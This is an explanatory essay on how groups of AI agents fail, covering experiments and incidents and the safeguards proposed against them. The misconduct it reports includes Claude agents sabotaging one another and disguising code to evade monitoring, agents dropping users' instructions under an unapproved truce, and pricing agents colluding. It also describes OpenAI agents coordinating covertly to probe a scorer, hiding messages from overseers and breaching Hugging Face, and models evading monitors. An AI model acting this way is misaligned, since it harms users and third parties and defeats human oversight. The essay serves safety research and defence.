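A conflict can begin by accident and become intentional. Anthropic showed this by giving three copies of the same Claude model incompatible tasks. Each copy worked on its own virtual computer and had to convert a Python program on a fourth computer, one into Rust, another into TypeScript and the third into Go. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

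The first clashes were accidental, since each agent was only doing its job. But agents running every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled the others' accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down competing processes. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. An agent running Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

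Anthropic classed a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a solution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but the Mythos agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Greater ability therefore let the agents use force sooner and did not make them gentler at the start.

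The sabotage passes the test of intention fairly clearly. An agent that shuts down a rival's program in a loop is trying to keep that program from running, and it would have no reason to do so if the program were certain to stay off. The truces fit this reading, because the agents removed their malicious code once they had agreed to stop competing. However, they had also learned that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile, which could have changed their aims. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised and asked for a human to intervene.

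These agents failed to distinguish accidental from intentional behaviour in one another. Each treated accidental interference as an attack and responded with a real one, which confirmed the others' suspicions.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language ran fastest. The TypeScript and Go agents accepted defeat and handed the program over to the Rust agent. The outcome was peaceful but still unexpected, because two agents had dropped their users' instructions under an agreement no user had approved.

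### Matching prices without messages

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, sellers with a private channel colluded by any definition: they agreed on minimum prices, and one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It is harder to say whether the sellers without a private channel colluded when they matched one another's prices through a public listings board.

In the earlier example with three sellers, one that undercut the shared price of 15 earned 120 instead of 50, but only until the others followed. Suppose the other two were certain to stay at 15 whatever it did. A seller that had matched them only to avoid a price war would cut its price at once and earn 120 in every round. Its reason for matching them was therefore to keep their prices high. A seller that simply charges what the others charge would stay at 15, and for that seller the high prices are a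 side effect.

Anthropic does not report a comparison of this kind. The agents were told to maximise profit, which makes a deliberate strategy plausible but does not establish one. Whether the agents acted deliberately matters less to buyers, who pay 15 either way, than to competition authorities, who usually have to show that sellers reached some form of agreement. A public price list is weak evidence of such an agreement.

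### Can researchers tell what a model intends?

Some researchers avoid speaking of a model's intentions. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning that words such as "believes" and "intends" lead people to think of AI systems as human. Others write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, or define lying by a language model without mentioning intent. Ward and colleagues answer that a behavioural test gives "intends" a precise meaning without requiring any claim about a model's inner life.

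That meaning of "intends" is enough to tell accident from intention. When we say that robot A intends to delay B, we predict that A will drive on if something else delays B, and anyone can check the prediction. It doesn't follow that A resents B or deserves blame.

A language model's written reasoning is a more direct but less certain kind of evidence, and it can reveal aims that the agent's messages conceal. One Rust agent in Anthropic's experiment proposed the speed contest to the others as a neutral solution, but wrote in its reasoning that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid seeming to pick a favourable measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem not to have written their reasoning for an audience. They worked hard to falsify their recorded commands but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have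 read it.

Still, a model may write down a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Investigators can also introduce errors when they select and interpret passages. For example, Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may be too charitable, because the AI agents that searched the transcripts for them often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

An agent's written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. If an agent writes that it is attacking a server to learn how the scorer works, researchers can rerun it in a sealed simulation with a description of the scorer already in its files. If the agent then leaves the server alone, it probably gave its real reason, but if it attacks anyway, it had some other reason or more than one.

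### Can a group have a goal that no member has?

Philosophers who study collective intention often require a group's members to have thoughts about one another and about what they are doing together. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) require less. They count a group as an agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what the group does. The group needs no leader, and its members don't have to share the goal.

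Their main example is the *actor-critic* method, a common form of reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, tries to predict the reward for each action accurately. The other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose that action 1 earns 3 and action 2 earns 8, but the critic starts by predicting 5 and 4. The actor chooses action 1 and earns 3, so the critic lowers that prediction to 3. The actor then chooses action 2, which is still predicted to earn 4, and earns 8, so the critic raises that prediction to 8. If the reward for action 2 later dropped to 2, the critic would lower its prediction and the actor would switch back to action 1. Neither component aims at the real reward, but we can predict how the pair responds to such changes by modelling it as one agent that maximises reward.

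Without a safeguard, this approach would find goals everywhere, because any behaviour is consistent with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. By that standard, two jammed robots are poor evidence that the pair has the goal of keeping the aisle closed, because they would stand there whatever else happened in the building.

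*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to measure how far a group of agents acts as a unit, without attributing human-like thought to them. It reports that getting agents to consider what the others might do moved groups from disorder towards stable pursuit of a shared objective. However, agents can coordinate closely to pursue a goal that each of them already has, so coordination alone does not show that the group has a goal of its own.

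In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called the subject speculative. The agents on OpenAI's message board are a more serious candidate. They called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm", and some did things that wouldn't make sense for an agent concerned only with its own score. For example, several left small programs in their work that would report to the board when the scorer examined it. An agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it could never use the report itself, and a faulty program could make it fail its task. Treating the whole board as a single agent trying to understand the scorer would have predicted these experiments better than considering each agent's own interest.

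But some members did have this goal. Agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and almost all those in the sample of 100 wanted information about the scorer. The group also often failed to act as a single agent. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. OpenAI reports that another agent's programs blocked a queue that others needed and that requests to pause them went unanswered. The board is better described as many agents with overlapping goals, some of which they had adopted from one another, than as a single agent with its own goal.

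### What the distinction changes

Investigators can look for the cause of an accidental failure in how the agents' tasks and surroundings interact. If the failure was intentional, they also need to find out what an agent stood to gain and why it treated the means as acceptable. In the decoy example, they would have to look for the cause outside the agents.

The remedies differ because an agent that is trying to cause an effect can look for another way to cause it. A wider aisle solves the problem of the robot that stops for a parcel, but the robot that is scored on its lead will find somewhere else to get in B's way unless its manufacturer changes the score. Similarly, after OpenAI cleared the first message board and restricted what agents could do on the shared service, later agents wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. The company now also plans to reward models that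 recognise a broken task and stop, so that agents have less reason to look for such channels. A robot that has copied a decoy was not trying to cause a jam, so the operator has to change which examples it learns from.

Whether behaviour was accidental or intentional does not by itself determine who is responsible for it. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His company had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Whether OpenAI took enough care is a separate question, and the answer depends on what its staff could have foreseen. On 27 June, after a security alert, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not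 need to be stopped. So by July some OpenAI staff already knew about the message board, even if they did not expect the attack on Hugging Face.

Hammond and colleagues list liability for harm that no single AI system caused as an unsolved problem of governance. Even when an agent acted intentionally, we still need to ask what people did. The manufacturer never told robot A to block the aisle, but it scored A on its lead over B, and anyone who read that scoring rule could have seen that it rewarded blocking.

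## Testing and protecting systems whose agents learn from one another

A test of a single agent leaves out whatever other agents would show it, tell it or do to it. For example, a manufacturer that tests robot A in an empty building does not learn how A will respond to robot B.

Group failures often need many rounds of interaction to emerge and spread, so a test that grades an agent's answer to a question will usually miss them, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The report, written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends running all the agents together in a sealed environment that closely resembles the real one.

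Such tests take a lot of running time. Ten agents that can each be in one of five states have 5¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 9.8 million. The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat their runs. They need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. At 12 hours each, the length of one of Anthropic's group experiments, those runs would take about 150 days of running time.

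### Testers that learn to provoke a failure

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Kidney and Denzinger (2006), in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, added a second group of agents to the environment and used a learning program to find ways the added agents could push the tested agents into unwanted behaviour. The added agents stand in for those the tested agents would interact with in real use, such as teammates, users or other systems.

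Kidney and Denzinger tried this on a team of agents that students had written for a course. The agents worked in a simulated city after an earthquake, where they had to find survivors and dig them out. Some of the rubble needed two or more agents digging in the same round, so agents benefited from cooperating, even with agents from another team. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds with two student agents and two testers.

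The testers made no decisions of their own. Each carried out a fixed list of actions, one per round, and the learning program improved these lists step by step:

1. It started with seven candidates, each containing a list for both testers.
2. It ran each candidate against the student agents and noted their score after every round. For hostile testers, the sum of these scores was the candidate's penalty.
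3. To choose a parent for a new candidate, it drew three candidates at random and took the best.
4. It made new candidates by joining the start of one parent's lists to the end of another's, or by changing the actions at one point. Some of these changes targeted the moment just before the students scored.
5. It replaced the worst candidates with the new ones and repeated the process for ten generations.

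Scoring every round lets the search reward partial progress. Suppose the students rescue one survivor in round 10 and another in round 40. The first counts for 41 rounds and the second for 11, so the penalty is 52. Testers that delay the first rescue until round 30 reduce the penalty to 32. The search will select these testers, even though the students still finish with two rescues.

Kidney and Denzinger also ran the search in the opposite direction, to find testers that helped the students as much as possible. Each search took about five hours. The table gives the students' scores in three worlds that the researchers designed and three random ones:

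| World | Students alone | With a second copy of their team | With helpful testers | With hostile testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

In most worlds, the student agents recognised that the hostile testers would not cooperate and carried on alone. In the first and third designed worlds, however, when a tester came near, the students did not even try to dig out survivors they could have reached without help. After a while they stopped acting altogether, although they had time and energy left. Lack of help does not explain this, because the students had scored 6 and 8 in the same worlds when alone.

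The search looked only for low scores, without a description of this fault, and the researchers discovered the fault when they examined the lowest-scoring runs. But a search with seven candidates and ten generations is small, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

The same approach could work for agents that learn by observation. In the warehouse, the tester could be a third robot, and the search could vary that robot's route until A or B picked up a habit that blocked the aisle. Each trial would take longer because A and B would need time to learn.

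### Long simulations and published tests

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a more open-ended test in which testers let agents interact in a sealed simulation, log everything and look for anything odd. Useful measures include the number of agents involved in a single event and the average length of a chain of interactions. Testers can also delay or corrupt messages to see whether the other agents notice and recover.

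Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give 100 steps as an example of how long to watch, but some behaviour takes longer to appear. On OpenAI's message board, about 13 hours passed between the first personal inbox and the first clear case of an agent copying one. The number of agents also matters. Reid and colleagues advise testers to start with a few agents and add more gradually, but Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that agents may copy much more readily in a large network than in a small one. A test result can also go out of date, because a booking agent that passed among a handful of others may be competing with dozens six months later.

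Developers publish few tests of groups of agents. They usually describe a model's safety tests in a system card, a document released with the model. In August 2026, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation knew of only two kinds of multi-agent test in system cards: some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business.

### How much more can a group do?

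It is also hard to measure how much working together adds to agents' abilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned separate agents to particular sections of the code. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws as a group and 21 when working separately.

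The group found almost 13 times as many as the separate agents, but it processed 27 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) against their 6.5 million. Per token, it found about three times as many. The separate agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Counting only finds in the core code, the group found about one and a half times as many per token, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

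Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the forum, because the group could also choose where to search. A cleaner test would give the same 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no forum. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so its total is not an upper limit on what separate agents can find. Anderson adds that real attacks may benefit more from coordination, partly because agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

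A single measure of teamwork can mislead in other ways. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Groups running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because the agents stayed out of one another's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that both shared files and completed most of their changes, though the games were poor with every model.

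### Limiting what agents can observe

Designers can sometimes repair a known failure by changing the agents' rewards, as Altmann and colleagues did. Operators also need protection against failures that nobody has seen yet. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. There are several other safeguards, and each has drawbacks.

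The most direct protection is to keep agents apart, since a behaviour cannot spread if the first agent to adopt it has no contact with others. OpenAI's agents made contact through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. After the attack, OpenAI removed this service from the research environment. It is also placing high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that a flaw in one layer does not open a way out. These changes make some research less convenient, because tasks that need packages or web pages now have to get them in more restricted ways.

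Cooperating agents need some contact, but an operator can limit it. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own, which prevents the first answer from starting a cascade. An operator can also restrict which agents talk to each other. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe NetSafe, a method that injects false or harmful content into some agents and measures how far it spreads through differently shaped networks. Networks that scored better on NetSafe's structural measures lost less performance under attack.

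Another option is for agents to send each other forms instead of free text. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent asks another to book a flight for an employee. If the request is free text, the second agent may guess the departure airport, but an empty field on a form would prompt it to ask. Agents can still misunderstand a form. A buyer's agent may enter "18" and "03-07-2026" to mean 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Filters that rewrite messages can also cause misunderstandings. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that a filter can remove context from a request, so that the receiving agent returns the wrong data or even sensitive data.

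### Recording where information came from

A record of origin identifies the author and source of every file, message or stored skill, and stays attached when another agent passes the material on. Reid and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In 2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, that agent created an empty file named as if it were an exported mailing list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

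A label showing that an agent had created the file without a source might have prevented this. The case did not test that remedy, which works only if agents read the labels and give them weight. On OpenAI's board, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proves only who wrote a message, not that it is true or that its author had any authority.

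Records of origin also require a separate identity for each agent. Many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for the package service, which makes it harder to trace an action to a particular agent. OpenAI stopped giving new agents this login in early July.

Such records can also help with training data, because a developer that knows which model produced a text can at least recognise the risk of subliminal learning. This risk is greatest between models that started from the same weights.

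### Teaching agents whom to trust and when to stop

OpenAI plans to train and test its models to withstand manipulation through unverified channels. Some evidence already suggests that training can help with a related problem, *prompt injection*, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to redirect an agent. In automated tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about 21 in 10,000 would succeed instead of 377.

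A peer's message can be harder to resist than an attack of this kind. An agent that posts a working cheat may give no instructions, and the cheat serves the reader's own goal. Training agents to resist others can also have side effects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic had trained it to withstand adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training out for Opus 4.8.

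An agent's misjudgement does less harm if its permissions do not depend on its judgement. Reid and colleagues recommend checking every sensitive action against the current authority of the person responsible, whatever other agents have said. Such a check should have rejected the "GO" that one of OpenAI's agents accepted from another. The check has to happen when the agent acts. In one of their examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent agrees to a price above $10,000 because it checked its limit only at the start.

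OpenAI also wants its models to recognise a broken task and stop. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and stopping scores 0. An agent with no honest solution and a 5% chance of cheating successfully has an expected score of 0.05 from cheating, so training will favour cheating over stopping. A score of 0.2 for stopping would reverse this, but it would also lead an agent to abandon a hard task that it could solve honestly one time in ten. A developer could instead reward stopping only on impossible tasks, but would then need to know which tasks are impossible.

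It can be difficult to establish whether an agent reached a correct answer in the intended way. ExploitGym's makers estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, yet OpenAI's models have produced correct answers to 78%. Either the estimate is too high, or the models got some of those answers without the intended break-in.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The company describes these experiments as preliminary. In its technical report, it attributes the drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

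Even if each agent becomes much less likely to compromise something, the risk for a group may still be considerable. For example, if the rate fell from 10% to 0.1% and 1,200 agents acted independently, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one compromised something. If that agent could post its method on a shared board, the outcome would depend on how many others followed, which OpenAI's test did not measure.

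Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. These include a system that blocks dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model. Leaving it on would have defeated the purpose of the test. Developers that run such tests therefore need protection that does not limit the model, such as stronger isolation and monitoring.

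### Mixing different models

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them corrects few errors. Mixing models can help, but the errors of different models are only partly independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. It found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In AI Village, the belief in the contact list spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

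Mixing models can also introduce a weakness, as when the attacker in the experiment by Jones and colleagues paired a capable model with a less guarded one. Variety is therefore easier to justify for monitors than for the agents doing the work. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitors.

### Watching the group as well as its members

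Each agent's record can look harmless even when the group's behaviour does not. One agent that leaves a note on a shared service may be storing it for later, but 53 agents exchanging notes within three hours are clearly in contact. To Anderson's knowledge, all current monitoring methods examine agents one at a time. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that this fails when someone divides a harmful job among several agents. Reid and colleagues suggest mapping how information moves between agents. For shared marketplaces, they also suggest pausing activity automatically when many agents suddenly do the same thing.

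OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning to more of its research. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a retrospective estimate for a known incident and does not show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary use.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's responders found the message board and let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a protocol that treats unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate. Speed matters because within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, according to Greenblatt (2026).

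People cannot read everything that a large group of agents writes. At ten seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's board would take one person 194 hours to read. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing the agents down when their output exceeds it. They also suggest planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

AI monitors can read more, but they need a lot of computing power and depend on agents writing informative reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of the training reward, because rewarding agents for satisfying a monitor may teach them to hide what they are doing.

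### What agents lose when they cannot share

The main objection to these safeguards is that they restrict the openness that also lets agents share useful skills and warnings. On OpenAI's board, agents warned one another not to repeat an experiment that had gone wrong, and one talked another out of manipulating a dataset's owner. Agents in Anthropic's bug-finding group built their own tools and specialised, and Anthropic expects such groups to outperform uncoordinated search in future.

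The strength of the objection depends on the task. ExploitGym was supposed to measure what each agent could do alone, so OpenAI would have lost nothing it wanted by keeping the agents apart. The bug-finding agents, however, shared a job and could not have reviewed one another's work without a forum.

When agents work on the same job, the content of their shared channel matters. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread even through the team's official record, but a teammate's specific warning made it much less common. Closing the record would have removed the warning as well as the bad example.

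Anthropic points out that people deal with dishonesty through reputations, courts and peer review, rather than by trusting everyone less. These make deception risky while still allowing a lone dissenter to be right. Agents have no equivalent yet. An open channel with lasting identities, recorded sources and visible corrections would be a step in that direction. For cooperative work, it seems a better default than either isolation or unrestricted contact, though this judgement is based on separate experiments, none of which compared the three directly.

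### Who can apply the safeguards

Which safeguards are possible depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, to which the warehouse examples below are an addition:

| Arrangement | Warehouse example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The operator owns and configures both robots | The operator can test, change or stop the whole system |
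| Several organisations accept common rules | Two companies run robots in one building under a contract | Each company controls its own robots, and the contract can require joint tests, shared logs and a way to settle disputes |
| No common authority | The robots meet unknown robots in a public street | Each owner can restrict its own robots, but reliable identities and general emergency stops need collective action |

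The agents on the message board belonged to the first arrangement. OpenAI ran all of them, so it had the authority to apply every safeguard described here. Hugging Face could protect its own servers but had no control over the agents.

When several organisations are involved, none of them can inspect the others' agents or reconstruct an incident from its own logs alone. An organisation also can't simply undo a purchase or recover data once another has received it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the organisations to agree in advance on joint tests, compatible records and a plan for responding to incidents. An organisation can enter this situation without noticing, for instance when a customer starts using an agent to contact the organisation's service agent.

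In open environments, some of the necessary institutions do not exist. The technical standards for proving an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. No operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. Agents with different owners already come into contact. In AISI's tests, an OpenAI agent reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left public.

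Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance who is accountable for each agent. When harm results from many individually reasonable actions, investigators may find no single decisive step, and so no obvious person to hold responsible. Reid and colleagues leave questions of legal liability to lawyers and regulators, and their report is not government policy.
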